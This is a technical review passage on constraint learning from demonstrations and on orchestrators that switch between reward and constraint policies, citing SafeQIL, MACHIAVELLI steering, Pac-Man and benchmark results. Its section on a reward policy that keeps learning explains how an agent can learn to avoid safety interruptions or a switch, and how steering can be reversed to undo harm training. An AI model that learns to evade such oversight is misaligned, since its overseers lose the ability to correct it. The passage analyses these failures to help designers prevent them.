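Because φ(s) is below 1, its logarithm is negative and acts as a penalty. If the task reward is 1, the combined reward is about 0.89 in a state with φ = 0.9, 0.15 with φ = 0.5, and −1.97 with φ = 0.1. A single Q-value sums these combined rewards over future steps, so an action in an unfamiliar state can still have a high Q-value if it leads back to familiar states.

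The algorithm also limits the Q-values of unfamiliar states. It finds a similar state in the demonstrations and lowers the unfamiliar state's Q-value if it exceeds the similar state's value. The published formula picks the state with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar, so anyone reproducing the work should check the code.

Papadopoulos and Vouros used demonstrations recorded by a person, which is rare in this literature. The person used a keyboard to record 40 runs of each of four tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks that record a cost for unsafe behavior. The learners aren't given this cost. The table gives average reward and cost per episode over three training runs. The human's cost was zero on every task. The third column shows a version of ICRL that keeps a probability distribution over constraints, and the fourth shows an imitation method.

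| Task | SafeQIL, reward / cost | Probabilistic ICRL, reward / cost | Imitation, reward / cost | No constraint, reward / cost | Human, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 7.2 / 45 | 27.5 / 49 | 11.4 |
| Circle within a boundary | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 11.9 / 34 | 58.8 / 392 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 0.1 / 98 | 19.5 / 299 | 14.1 |
| Push an object | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 0.8 / 88 | 1.5 / 245 | 7.5 |

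SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% on the goal task and by 77% to 93% on the others, compared with an unconstrained agent. It was also less erratic than the other learners, one of which had a higher cost on the goal task than the unconstrained agent. But its results were robust only in comparison with theirs. Its cost never came close to the human's cost of zero, and it earned much less reward than the human on three of the four tasks. On the button and pushing tasks its average reward was negative, so it lowered the cost there but failed to do the task.

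On the goal task, removing the algorithm's penalty for unfamiliar states raised the average cost from 34 to 45. Removing the separate updates on demonstrated steps lowered the cost to 8 but also lowered the reward to −3.7, which suggests that the agent avoided danger by giving up on the task.

On the goal and pushing tasks, nearly all the methods generally did worse when given two, four or eight times as many demonstrations. The researchers suspect that the demonstrator's strategy drifted between recording sessions, so that similar states were paired with conflicting actions. If they are right, a designer who collects more data should also check that it is consistent.

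SafeQIL's classifier, like others trained on demonstrations, can label a safe but unvisited state as dangerous. The algorithm produces no separate constraint that a designer could inspect to find such errors.

### Modeling human deliberation

Glazier and colleagues combine already trained policies using an orchestrator based on multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model of choice in which a person considers one attribute of the options at a time. A student choosing lunch might think about taste, then health, then taste again, building up a preference for each dish. The student chooses when a preference reaches a threshold or time runs out.

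In the orchestrator, the options are the possible actions and the attributes are the two policies. One policy maximizes the task reward, and the other maximizes the task reward minus penalties learned with the residual-penalty method. At each moment of deliberation, the orchestrator picks one policy at random, with set probabilities. Each action's preference then changes by the probability that this policy gives it, minus the average probability of the other actions. Earlier preferences fade slightly, and similar actions weaken each other's preferences.

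Glazier and colleagues use three actions to illustrate the difference from ordinary averaging:

| Action | Probability under π_R | Probability under π_C | Gain when attending to π_R | Gain when attending to π_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

Suppose the orchestrator attends to π_C, then π_R, then π_R again, and preferences fade by 10% per step. The preference for action 3 goes from −0.25 to +0.025 to +0.27, and the preference for action 1 takes the opposite values. If deliberation ends there, the agent takes action 3.

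People often favor a compromise such as action 2, and Glazier and colleagues use this example to argue that their model can do the same. A weighted average can't favor action 2, because it always gives it a probability of 1/3 and gives one of the others at least as much. But under their printed equations, action 2 never leads either. Its gain is always zero, and any weakening from the other two actions cancels out because it is equally similar to both. Random noise in each comparison, which some versions of the theory include, could let it win sometimes.

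They also prove that decision field theory can reproduce any set of choice probabilities. The proof uses one attribute per action and scores that the designer chooses. The orchestrator has only two attributes, and its scores come from the policies, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

The experiments compared three orchestrators on 100 random grids, with 200 demonstrations per grid. The weighted-average orchestrator samples an action from the averaged probabilities. The greedy one takes the action with the highest Q-value under either policy. If the learned penalties are never negative, as the definition requires, subtracting them cannot raise a Q-value, so the greedy orchestrator should always follow π_R and ignore the constraint.

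At every weighting, the decision-field orchestrator reached the goal in fewer steps than the weighted average, with lower penalties and fewer violations. It also behaved more like an optimal agent that knew the true penalties, especially when the constraint had a high weight. Glazier and colleagues suggest that averaging dilutes the constraint, while most deliberation steps focus on it.

A simpler explanation is that the weighted average is more random. Even with all the weight on one policy, it samples from that policy's probabilities, while the decision-field orchestrator always takes the policy's best action. An agent that takes the weighted average's most probable action would be a useful control. The experiments also don't show that the trade-offs are human-like, because the demonstrations came from an optimal program. Glazier and colleagues plan to run experiments with people.

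### Steering an agent that already plays for reward

Retraining an agent can be slow and expensive. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu et al., AAAI 2026) changes a trained agent's action probabilities while it plays, without retraining it. The paper uses MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based games whose choices are labeled for behavior such as deception, killing and seeking power. Agents trained only to score points tend to do all three often.

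The researchers trained a separate text classifier for each kind of behavior on labeled choices from the benchmark's training games. The rules therefore come from labels instead of demonstrations. During play, the classifier gives a low probability to actions that it considers harmful, and the agent acts on the average

(1 − α) × the agent's probability + α × the classifier's probability

where α, from 0 to 1, plays a role similar to λ. The table gives average results on ten test games. Points are a percentage of those available, and the other columns set a random player to 100.

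| Agent | Points | All violations | Power-seeking | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 | 162 | 142 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 | 101 | 79 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 | 50 | 65 |
| Harm penalty during training | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 102 | 98 |

Each steered agent is meant to avoid one kind of behavior. The columns for killing and deception show the agents steered against those behaviors, and the totals are averages over all the steered agents. With α = 0.5, violations fell by 62 points and power-seeking by 67 compared with the agent trained to score points.

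Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that steering produces more ethical behavior than training with a penalty. The totals support this only narrowly, and steering loses many more points. The agent trained with a harm penalty kept 93% of the original points and achieved about nine-tenths of the reduction in violations that steering at α = 0.5 did. The steered agent kept 53% of the points, and its totals were close to those of a random player. Steering needs no retraining, however, and can strongly reduce one chosen behavior, such as killing.

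Averaging probabilities can't enforce a hard constraint unless α is 1. If the agent would kill with probability 90% and the classifier allows 5%, the average at α = 0.5 is 47.5%. Getting it below 10% takes an α above 0.94, which leaves the original agent almost no influence on any choice. A designer who wants a prohibition should remove the forbidden action and let the agent choose among the rest. This would make the classifier's errors matter more, and the classifiers averaged about 89% accuracy.

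Agents steered away from killing also tended to cause less physical harm and steal less, but they tended to deceive and spy more. Mujtaba and colleagues think this is because the games often offer a milder violation as the alternative to a severe one.

The researchers also reversed the steering on agents trained with the harm penalty. Deception, killing and intended harm rose close to the levels of agents trained only for points. They present this as a way to correct a rule that proves wrong, but anyone who controls the steering can also use it to undo most of the earlier training on those behaviors.

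### Learning the weight itself

Most of these methods require someone to choose a weight, and Noothigattu and colleagues left open whether λ could be learned from demonstrations. *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to learn such weights. The method first learns a reward for each value, such as efficiency or sustainability, from people's judgments about which of two options serves that value better. It then uses a particular person's choices to infer how much weight they give each value.

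In their example, a driver chooses between two routes. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets totals of −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the highway, so they take the highway even though it is slower.

From this choice alone, an observer can infer that efficiency has less than 73% of the total weight. If the driver later picks a route that is 0.9 better on efficiency and 0.8 worse on sustainability than the alternative, efficiency must have more than 47% of the weight. Each choice sets a limit on the weight, and choices between routes the driver values almost equally narrow the range most.

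The weight can be learned, but only from evidence separate from the evidence for the rewards. In Pac-Man, any λ from just above 0.22 to 1 produces an agent that spares the ghosts, so a designer can't determine from the ghost-avoiding games which of those values the demonstrators would choose. To narrow the range, the designer would need games in which eating a ghost is sometimes worth it, or answers to questions like those that Peschl and colleagues use.

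Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people choose rationally, agree on what each value means in the setting, and have preferences that are a weighted sum of those values. The last assumption excludes a person who would never trade one value for any amount of another. The researchers test their algorithms in two simulations, one about firefighting and one about routes on a road network modeled on Shanghai.

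Like λ, the learned weights depend on the scale of the scores, so a designer who reuses them in another system also has to use the same scales. Glazier and colleagues' residual penalty is already in points of task reward, so it needs no separate weight.

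## How switching between policies fails and can be exploited

Even with a sensible λ and two good policies, an agent can behave badly, because switching produces behavior that neither policy shows on its own. For example, a delivery robot works in a neighborhood where people walk around a private yard instead of through it. The reward policy π_R cuts through the yard and takes 4 minutes. The constraint policy π_C uses the street and takes 10. The gate to the yard is 2 minutes from the start, in the wrong direction for the street. When the robot reaches the gate, the orchestrator gives control to π_C for the rest of the trip.

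### Values that assume the wrong future

At the start, the orchestrator compares the two policies' values. The value of π_R is calculated as if π_R kept control to the end, which would give a 4-minute trip. So the orchestrator picks π_R, the robot drives to the gate, and π_C takes over and turns back. The trip takes 2 + 2 + 10 = 14 minutes, instead of the 10 it would have taken with π_C in control from the start.

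The payoff that Noothigattu and colleagues use has the same weakness. Suppose λ is 0.4 and Pac-Man is about to eat a capsule with two ghosts nearby. The game value V^R includes up to 400 points for the ghosts, or 240 after weighting by 0.6. But π_C takes over as soon as the ghosts are scared, so the agent never collects those points. The constraint value V^C doesn't correct this, because it is calculated as if π_C keeps playing and so includes no penalty for eating the ghosts. The table counts only the ghosts and ignores discounting.

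| What happens after the capsule | Game points × 0.6 | Learned penalty × 0.4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_R plays on and eats both ghosts | +240 | −744 | −504 |
| π_C plays on and eats neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What the payoff formula adds up | +240 | 0 | +240 |

No way of playing is worth +240. The formula takes the points from one future and the clean record from another.

In Pac-Man the damage is probably small. The agent may detour to a capsule, which stops the ghosts from catching it for 40 frames but also starts the only period in which it can break the rule. The robot loses 4 minutes on every delivery.

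*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) studies a general version of this problem. The agent has several subagents, each with its own reward function and Q-values, and an arbitrator that picks the action with the highest total Q-value. If the subagents use Q-learning, each updates its estimates as if the best next action for its own reward would follow, and the whole agent behaves suboptimally. If they use Sarsa instead, each updates its estimates using the action the whole agent actually took next, and the whole agent reaches the optimal policy.

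An engineer can apply the same remedy to a switch without retraining π_R or π_C, by re-estimating their values from runs of the combined agent. After each step, V^R(s) moves toward r^R + γV^R(s′), whichever policy acts in s′, and V^C(s) is updated the same way with the constraint reward. After enough trips, the value of heading for the gate reflects 14 minutes instead of 4, and the orchestrator chooses π_C at the start. New choices change the values again, so the choices and values have to settle together. The guarantee for Sarsa doesn't carry over, because the arbitrator can choose any action, while the orchestrator can choose only between the two moves the policies recommend.

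An engineer can easily find the error in a log by comparing V^R at each step with the points the agent went on to collect and looking for places where the prediction is consistently too high. In Pac-Man, these places should cluster around the capsules.

Designers of hierarchical agents, which hand control to subroutines and take it back, face a related problem. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012) explain in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* that an agent may behave poorly if it ignores the value of the state in which a subroutine ends, but that representing this value explicitly can take a lot of computation because it depends on all later rewards. They show that in many cases a designer can avoid both problems by building the value out of Q-functions from higher levels of the program. A handover from π_R to π_C also ends a subroutine in this sense, and an orchestrator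 that sees two features can represent little of what follows.

### Low regret and poor results

Agrawal and Goyal's theorem bounds only regret, which does not account for how a choice changes later contexts. Suppose π_R makes the robot hurry. With a charged battery, the robot earns 5 points in one step, but it then has to recharge and earns 1 point in the next step, whichever policy is in control. Under π_C, the robot drives gently, earns 4 points per step and never has to recharge.

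An orchestrator that sees the battery level and learns from immediate rewards will choose π_R whenever the battery is charged, because π_R then earns 5 points and π_C earns 4. Its regret is zero, but it earns only 3,000 points over 1,000 steps, while π_C alone would have earned 4,000.

Noothigattu and colleagues add the value of the next state to the payoff, which fixes the example. With γ = 0.9 and values that assume π_C keeps acting, hurrying is worth 38.3 and driving gently is worth 40. But the fix depends on the accuracy of the values, which again assume the wrong future behavior.

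The theorem also assumes a fixed link between context and payoff. When an orchestrator switches between policies, that link can drift, because the states that produce a given context depend on which policy has been in control. Early in training, when the choices are nearly random, many of the states five squares from a scared ghost occur after π_R has been chasing it. Later, if π_C is usually in control, most of them occur after Pac-Man has been running away. The orchestrator weights all past steps equally, so once a policy has acted 10,000 times, a new step gets about 1/10,000 of the weight. An engineer can give old steps less weight so that the estimates follow the drift.

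Thompson sampling is also risky when the constraint is hard, because it explores by acting. If the difference between the two estimated payoffs is twice the spread of the random draws, the worse policy is still chosen about 2.3% of the time. Over a scared period of 40 frames, π_R would control about one step. That is rarely enough to eat a ghost, but one wrong step on a highway may cause a crash. After training, an engineer can remove this risk by using the average weights instead of random draws.

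All of these problems can occur even when regret is low. A better check is to run π_R alone, π_C alone and the combined agent, and compare their totals on the same weighted score. If either policy alone scores higher than the combined agent, the switching is losing points. A more thorough remedy is to treat the choice between policies as its own reinforcement learning problem, with the two policies as actions, so that each choice gets credit for everything that follows it. The context must then contain enough information to predict the next context. The distance to the nearest scared ghost isn't enough, because it doesn't indicate when Pac-Man is about to eat a capsule.

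### Standing still and going back and forth

Sometimes a combined agent pursues none of its components' goals. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, analyze agents in which several advisors, each trained on part of the task, send their Q-values to an aggregator that picks the action with the highest weighted sum. Their simplest example has two goals, one per advisor, and reaching either ends the run. The agent can go for goal 1, go for goal 2 or wait. If each goal is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, going for a goal scores 1 in total. Waiting scores 0.9 with each advisor, because each estimate is based on the agent going for that advisor's goal in the next step. The sum is 1.8, so the agent waits, and since the values are the same in the next step, it waits again.

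Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. With two equal goals, the agent gets stuck whenever γ is above 0.5. Adding randomness doesn't help, because waiting has the highest total score. The agent can also get stuck when reaching a goal doesn't end the run. In another example, three fruits lie in different directions around the agent, and each step toward one is a step away from the other two. When γ is above 0.5, bumping into the wall has the highest total score.

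This was tested in Pac-Boy, a small game modeled on Pac-Man. The maze has 76 positions, and a game lasts at most 300 steps. Eating a fruit earns 1 point, and touching a ghost loses 10 points. Each possible fruit has its own advisor. The advisors use different assumptions about the moves after the next one.

| Assumed future moves | Discount factor γ | Result in Pac-Boy |
|---|---|---|
| The best ones for the advisor's own reward | 0.9 | Went to the middle of the maze and stayed until a ghost came close |
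| The best ones for the advisor's own reward | 0.4 | Near-optimal |
| Random ones | 0.9 | Rarely ate all the fruit |
| Those of the combined agent | 0.9 | Near-optimal |

The stalled agent in the first row avoided the ghosts perfectly, so counting violations would have made it look successful. A sign of stalling is a lack of violations combined with little progress, such as games that run to the time limit.

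A low discount factor prevents stalling because an advisor then loses too much by waiting. Laroche and colleagues prove that no state can be an attractor in a deterministic task with n possible moves if every move can be undone, no reward is negative and γ is at most 1/(n − 1). With four moves the limit is one third, so the proof does not cover the 0.4 that worked in the table. A low γ also makes advisors short-sighted. With γ = 0.4, a fruit five steps away is worth only about 0.01, and when the researchers added random noise to the rewards, the advisors could no longer reliably detect distant fruit. Advisors that predicted the combined agent's moves did better, even when the noise had 100 times the variance.

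Having each advisor assume that future moves are random also rules out attractors, but it makes the agent too cautious, since a random walk near a ghost or across a narrow bridge often ends badly. Having advisors predict the combined agent's moves is again the on-policy remedy. Laroche and colleagues prove that this leads to the best overall policy if every advisor sees the full state. If each sees only part of it, they can't guarantee that learning converges, though it did in all their experiments.

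An orchestrator that chooses between π_R and π_C can't wait unless one of them outputs a wait action, but it can get stuck in a loop. Suppose it uses π_C within 3 meters of the yard's gate and π_R beyond that. π_R drives the robot toward the gate, π_C turns it around within 3 meters, and π_R turns it back once it is farther away. The robot repeats this and never delivers its package, though either policy alone would have delivered it. The loop appears in the log as frequent switches between policies at the same few states.

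A common fix is to use different distances for the two switches, for example handing over to π_C at 3 meters and back to π_R at 30. This stops the rapid alternation but may only make the loop bigger. Leaving π_C in control until the delivery is complete ends the loop. Only the switch back to π_R should be delayed, because requiring π_R to stay in control for a minimum time would postpone the handovers that prevent violations.

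### Handing over too late

An orchestrator can hand control to π_C too late for π_C to prevent the violation, as when the car with weak brakes starts braking at the strong car's distance. The interval between checks makes this worse. If the orchestrator checks once per second, a car that travels at 20 m/s and needs 25 meters to stop can cover another 20 meters before the next check, so the handover has to come 45 meters before the point where the car must have stopped.

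Late handover is possible in Pac-Man too. The agent can't break the rule while no ghost is scared, but π_R is in control then, so it determines when and where Pac-Man eats the capsule. If Pac-Man eats it right beside a ghost, π_C takes over with a scared ghost on the next square, and Pac-Man may eat the ghost by accident. π_R has an incentive to eat capsules near ghosts, since scared ghosts are easier to catch when they are close. π_C would have had no such incentive, so it may have had little training in the resulting states.

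A trained π_C is worse than the best possible controller, so it will also fail from some states outside the backward reachable tube that Qadri and colleagues describe. A designer therefore can't rely on the tube alone to decide when to switch.

An engineer who uses the log of which policy was in control to assign blame can therefore blame the wrong one. If Pac-Man eats a ghost two steps after a handover, the log shows π_C in control, even though π_R made the mistake. A cluster of violations just after handovers suggests this problem. To confirm it, the engineer can restart π_C many times from the state just before each handover and from a state several steps earlier. If π_C obeys the rule from the earlier state but not from the later one, the switch came too late.

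A better rule looks one move ahead. Let F(s) be the average number of violations still to come if π_C plays on from state s, and let F(s, a) be the same number if the agent first makes move a. The orchestrator may let π_R make its move a_R only if

F(s, a_R) ≤ F(s)

Suppose π_C would cause 0.01 violations on average starting from the square next to the capsule. If π_R eats the capsule first, that average rises to 0.4. The rule blocks the move, even though no ghost is scared yet.

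If the numbers are exact, a combined agent that follows this rule at every step breaks the constraint no more often on average than π_C does, because no permitted move raises the expected total number of violations. The rule wrongly assumes that π_C will control all later steps, but the error is harmless here because the real agent does at least as well on the constraint as the assumed one.

The numbers will not be exact, though, and the errors add up over a game. An error of 0.001 per move in F allows up to 0.15 extra violations in a game of 150 moves, five times the 0.03 ghosts per game that π_C eats on its own. Estimating F that precisely takes many simulated games, because an event with probability 0.001 happens only about ten times in 10,000 runs.

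The constraint half of the Pac-Man payoff makes a similar comparison, since it scores π_R's move by what happens if π_C plays from then on. But Noothigattu and colleagues add the game's points to it, so a large enough gain can outweigh an expected violation. They also fit the combined payoff to a single distance. The one-step rule keeps the comparison separate from the points and applies it first.

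### Violations that add up

Suppose the yard's owner tolerates one crossing a day. π_R crosses in the morning and then stays on the street. π_C takes the street in the morning and crosses in the afternoon, when the street is busy. Tested alone, each policy crosses once a day, which is within the limit. But if the orchestrator uses π_R in the morning and π_C in the afternoon, the robot crosses twice.

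Switching policies during the day combines the part of one policy's day that contains a violation with the part of the other's that contains one, so both violations occur on the same day. Tossing a coin at the start to choose one policy for the whole day, as in the mixtures that Abbeel and Ng use, avoids this.

The violation rate can more than double, because a handover can leave the second policy in an unfamiliar state where its usual rate no longer applies. An engineer can see the problem by listing violations by time of day and by the policy in control. In this example, π_R's violations happen in the morning and π_C's in the afternoon, and the orchestrator runs each policy at the time when it commits the most violations.

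The one-step rule works in this case. In the morning, F(s) is 1 because π_C will cross once in the afternoon. If π_R crosses now and π_C then takes over, the total would be 2 crossings, so the rule blocks π_R's crossing.

This keeps the robot within the limit but gives up the faster morning delivery. The designer can recover that delivery by adding the number of crossings so far to the state and training π_C to use it. If the robot crosses in the morning, π_C then keeps it on the street in the afternoon, for a total of 1 crossing, which the rule allows. If each policy counted only its own crossings, the robot could cross once under each and exceed the limit.

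Shared counts don't solve the problem for rules that allow no violations, because even small risks matter. If each of 20 daily handovers has a 0.5% chance of a violation, at least one violation happens on about 10% of days. An engineer can reduce that risk only by making each handover safer or switching less often.

### A reward policy that keeps learning

Noothigattu and colleagues trained both policies before the orchestrator, so π_R couldn't adapt to the switch. A policy that keeps training while the switch is in place may learn to avoid whatever triggers it.

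*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this in cases where a person or program interrupts an agent by temporarily replacing its policy with another. In one example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes inside or carry boxes in from outside, which is more important and earns more reward. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it in. These interruptions reduce the reward the robot gets from working outside, so it has more reason to stay inside, although nobody meant to change the task.

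In a second example, one policy earns 1 per step but passes through a state where an interruption can force a move that earns nothing. Another policy earns 0.9 per step and is never interrupted. With γ = 0.5, the first is worth 2 without interruptions but less than 1.75 if they happen at least half the time, while the second is worth 1.8. An agent that learns from its actual results will settle on the second policy and never enter the state where the interruption happens.

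Whether the agent learns this depends on the next move that it uses to update its estimates.

| Learning method | Next move used in the update | What the switch teaches the policy in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one with the highest estimated value | Nothing |
| Sarsa | The one the agent actually made, even if the switch forced it | To avoid states where the switch acts, if that pays |
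| Safe Sarsa | One drawn from the agent's own policy | Nothing |
| Direct search for the policy with the highest total reward | None | To respond to the switch in any way that raises the total |

Orseau and Armstrong prove the first three rows and leave the last one open. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, cover the last row and extend the analysis to any difference between the move a policy chooses and the move the agent makes. They also show that whether an algorithm ignores the switch depends on which next move goes into its update. Earlier researchers had suspected that it depended on whether the algorithm learns about the policy it follows, as standard Sarsa does, or can learn about a different one, as Q-learning does. But a version of Sarsa that still learns about its own policy ignores the switch just as Q-learning does.

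The proofs cover only long-run behavior, and their conditions may not hold for a safety switch. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out tasks where it can damage itself beyond repair. It must also keep trying every action in every state, so Orseau and Armstrong make the switch deliberately fail to act some of the time, less often as training goes on. In one of their schedules, the switch acts with probability at most 1 − c/log t after t steps, where c is between 0 and 1. With c = 1, that limit is 93% after a million steps, so the switch still fails at least about one time in fourteen. A designer with a hard constraint can't accept that, so such an agent needs to learn in a simulator.

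This remedy is compatible with the one for wrong futures, where the values had to take the switch into account, because the two apply to different parts of the system. The orchestrator's values should include the handovers so that they reflect what the combined agent will do. A reward policy that keeps learning should get its recommendations from a separate set of values that leaves the handovers out.

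Under Q-learning, π_R never learns from the switch that the yard is off limits, so it will keep proposing to cross it, and the agent will depend on the switch each time. If someone removes the switch, the robot will drive through the yard. A designer who wants π_R to learn the rule should add a penalty for crossing to its reward, so that it learns from the crossing itself. Langlois and Everitt found a related drawback in a small test world where an agent could take a drink that made its later moves unreliable. The algorithms that ignored outside interference left their off switch alone, but they also took the drink.

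Handovers can fall because the robot has learned to stay away from the yard, as the designer wanted, or because it still crosses the yard but no longer triggers the switch. To tell these cases apart, an engineer has to count crossings with a method that doesn't rely on the orchestrator's features. If handovers fall and crossings don't, the policy has adapted to the switch.

Freezing π_R doesn't fully prevent this if people choose among frozen policies. Suppose a team trains 20 reward policies and keeps the one that scores highest with the switch in place. The team is then selecting for total reward, as in the last row of the table, and will tend to pick a policy that rarely triggers the switch. The team can instead choose by the score without the switch and use the combined agent only to reject candidates that break the rule.

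### What the switch cannot see

The Pac-Man orchestrator knows only how far away the nearest scared ghost is. It makes the same choice when the ghost has 39 frames of fear left as when it has one, and when a second scared ghost is right behind the first. For any given context, it learns the average payoff over all the states that look the same to it. Suppose that π_R's move is worth 1 point more than π_C's in nine of ten such states and 5 points less in the tenth. The average advantage of π_R is then

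0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.4

so the orchestrator always chooses π_R and accepts the loss in the tenth state. If two states in ten were of the bad kind, the average would be −0.2 and it would always choose π_C. The choice therefore depends on how often each kind of state came up in training, and the same orchestrator may be wrong in a maze with a different layout. More training doesn't help, since it only makes the average more precise.

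Anyone who can influence the features the orchestrator receives can also influence which policy acts. A feature can also be wrong by accident, for example when a failed sensor reports that nothing is nearby.

To check whether the context is missing a feature, an engineer can train two models to predict the difference between the policies' payoffs, one using only the context and the other using the full state. If the full-state model is much more accurate, the context leaves out relevant information. Grouping the context model's errors by other variables, such as the time left on the scared timer, can identify the missing feature. The engineer can then add it to the context, though the result is somewhat harder to interpret.

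Another option is to keep the orchestrator simple and apply the one-step rule after it, as a separate check that uses the full state. When the orchestrator picks π_R, the check replaces π_R's move with π_C's if π_R's move would lead to more expected violations. The log should record every replacement, because frequent replacements in one kind of state suggest that the orchestrator is missing a feature.

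Giving control to π_C by default when a reading is missing or implausible works in the yard but can fail elsewhere, because π_C learned from demonstrations in which the readings were presumably correct. A car that loses its distance sensor on the highway may be no safer under π_C than under π_R, so the designer needs a third behavior for that case, such as slowing down gradually and pulling over.

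## Testing the finished agent and what the test can show

An agent that stalls in the middle of a maze never breaks a rule about ghosts, and an agent with a badly wrong constraint can copy its demonstrators perfectly. A tester therefore needs three separate measurements:

- how much of the truly forbidden area the learner found, and how much of what it marked is really forbidden
- how often the agent breaks the true rule
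- how much task reward the agent still earns, compared with the best that an obedient agent could earn

Zhang and colleagues measured all three in their simulated mazes and added a control, a planner that knew the true map. In the four mazes, it spent 1.8%, 3.2%, 0% and 6.0% of its steps in forbidden areas, because the controller that followed its planned paths cut corners. With the learned maps, the figures were 4.2%, 8.5%, 8.0% and 9.3%. Most of the violations in the last maze would probably have happened even with a perfect map, but the learned map accounts for all of those in the third.

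In one of the mazes, an imitation learner broke the rule on 0.1% of its steps but reached the goal from 5 of 20 starting points, so comparing agents by violation rate alone would favor it.

The overlap between the learned and true maps also can't show whether a method would have drawn the forbidden area too large. Different methods produce scores on different scales, so Zhang and colleagues marked the highest-scoring 15% of the map as forbidden for every method. The overlap therefore measures only whether a method puts the forbidden area in the right place.

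### The standard benchmark

These measurements require knowing the true rule. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published in its final form in 2023, provides tasks with known rules that several later papers reuse. Five of them are simulated robot tasks. HalfCheetah, Ant and Walker must not go more than 3 units behind their start, and Swimmer must not go more than 0.5 units ahead. In the fifth task, a cart that balances a pole earns up to ten times as much per step on the left as on the right, but must not go more than 0.015 units to the left.

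The other two tasks use 3,041 scenarios cut from recordings of German highway traffic. The agent drives one car among the recorded ones. In one task it must stay below 40 m/s, and in the other it must keep at least 20 m from other cars.

The researchers trained an expert on each task with the true rule and kept only the runs that obeyed it as demonstrations. They did not use the recorded drivers because nobody knows which rules those drivers followed. They also checked that each rule matters, meaning that an agent trained without it breaks it to get more reward.

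The researchers chose the highway rules partly for convenience. At the recordings' average speed of about 30 m/s, the usual advice to stay two seconds behind the next car means a gap of 60 m. When they tried that gap, even an agent that knew the rule kept driving off the road to maintain it. They settled on 20 m, which is two-thirds of a second at that speed. An agent with a perfect score has learned the benchmark's rule but may not drive safely.

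The benchmark compares four methods. The first, an imitation method, lowers the reward when the agent behaves unlike the expert. The second uses a classifier to distinguish the expert's runs from the agent's and passes the result to a constrained solver. The third is the method of Anwar and colleagues. The fourth, which the researchers introduced, learns a probability distribution over constraints. Each table cell lists the average reward, then the percentage of runs with a violation.

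| Task | Imitation penalty | Classifier | Anwar and colleagues | Distribution over constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,480 / 0 | 870 / 47 | 3,020 / 40 | 3,810 / 0 |
| Ant | 7,210 / 0 | 12,000 / 0 | 8,550 / 0 | 13,700 / 2 |
| Pole on a cart | 0.9 / 100 | 5.7 / 58 | 1.0 / 73 | 6.6 / 39 |
| Walker | 28 / 0 | 49 / 0 | 127 / 19 | 93 / 7 |
| Swimmer | 578 / 42 | 142 / 84 | 64 / 88 | 191 / 59 |
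| Highway, speed | −19.3 / 14 | −0.3 / 33 | 1.0 / 31 | −0.9 / 24 |
| Highway, distance | −17.0 / 19 | 3.8 / 33 | 2.2 / 41 | 4.6 / 31 |

The researchers' own method generally did best, though not in every comparison. On the highway, the reward differences among the last three methods are much smaller than the variation between runs, which is about 11 points. The imitation method had the fewest highway violations, but it drove off the road far more often than the others. On the cart task, the best method earned 6.6 points, while an agent that balanced the pole on the right for all 100 steps would earn 10 and never break the rule.

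The researchers define reward in two ways, as the reward an agent collects before its first violation and as the reward from runs without any violation. The imitation method broke the rule in every run of the cart task and still scored 0.9, so that figure must come from the first definition. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* states the second, so its rewards may not be comparable with these.

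The main scores measure only behavior and reward. To check the constraint itself, the researchers used 7-by-7 grids with four different sets of forbidden cells and drew the recovered maps next to the true ones. Most methods matched the expert's behavior well, but their maps differed significantly from the true ones, usually because the learner forbade too many cells.

When the researchers put violations in more of the demonstrations, the learned policies broke the rule more often and earned less. The method of Anwar and colleagues held up best, though it too did much worse once 80% of the demonstrations contained violations. When the highway agent had to learn the speed and distance rules together, its reward fell significantly but its violation rates barely changed.

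### What later papers did with it

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* tests its method on all seven tasks, adding random noise to the robots' movements and repeating each experiment 50 times. At a confidence level of 70%, the method brought the share of runs with violations below 30% during training on every robot task except the cart, where all the methods did poorly. It also earned more reward than the other methods. On the Walker robot, raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% lowered both violations and reward, so neither measure alone is enough to judge which setting is better.

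*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same benchmark and also tests whether the learned cost transfers to other agents. Liu and colleagues list other methods that reuse the tasks with noisy dynamics.

In each of these tasks, the learner has to find only one threshold on one quantity, such as a position or a speed, though the robot's state may contain over a hundred numbers. No task includes a promise, a duty to act, or a rule with an exception. Success on these tasks also may not carry over to human demonstrations. When Papadopoulos and Vouros used a human demonstrator, the benchmark's strongest method incurred more cost on one task than an agent with no constraint.

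They also tuned every method toward a good balance of reward and true cost, which can make the test results too favorable. In a real application nobody knows the true cost, so a designer would have to choose the settings without it and could expect worse results.

### How little Pac-Man could show

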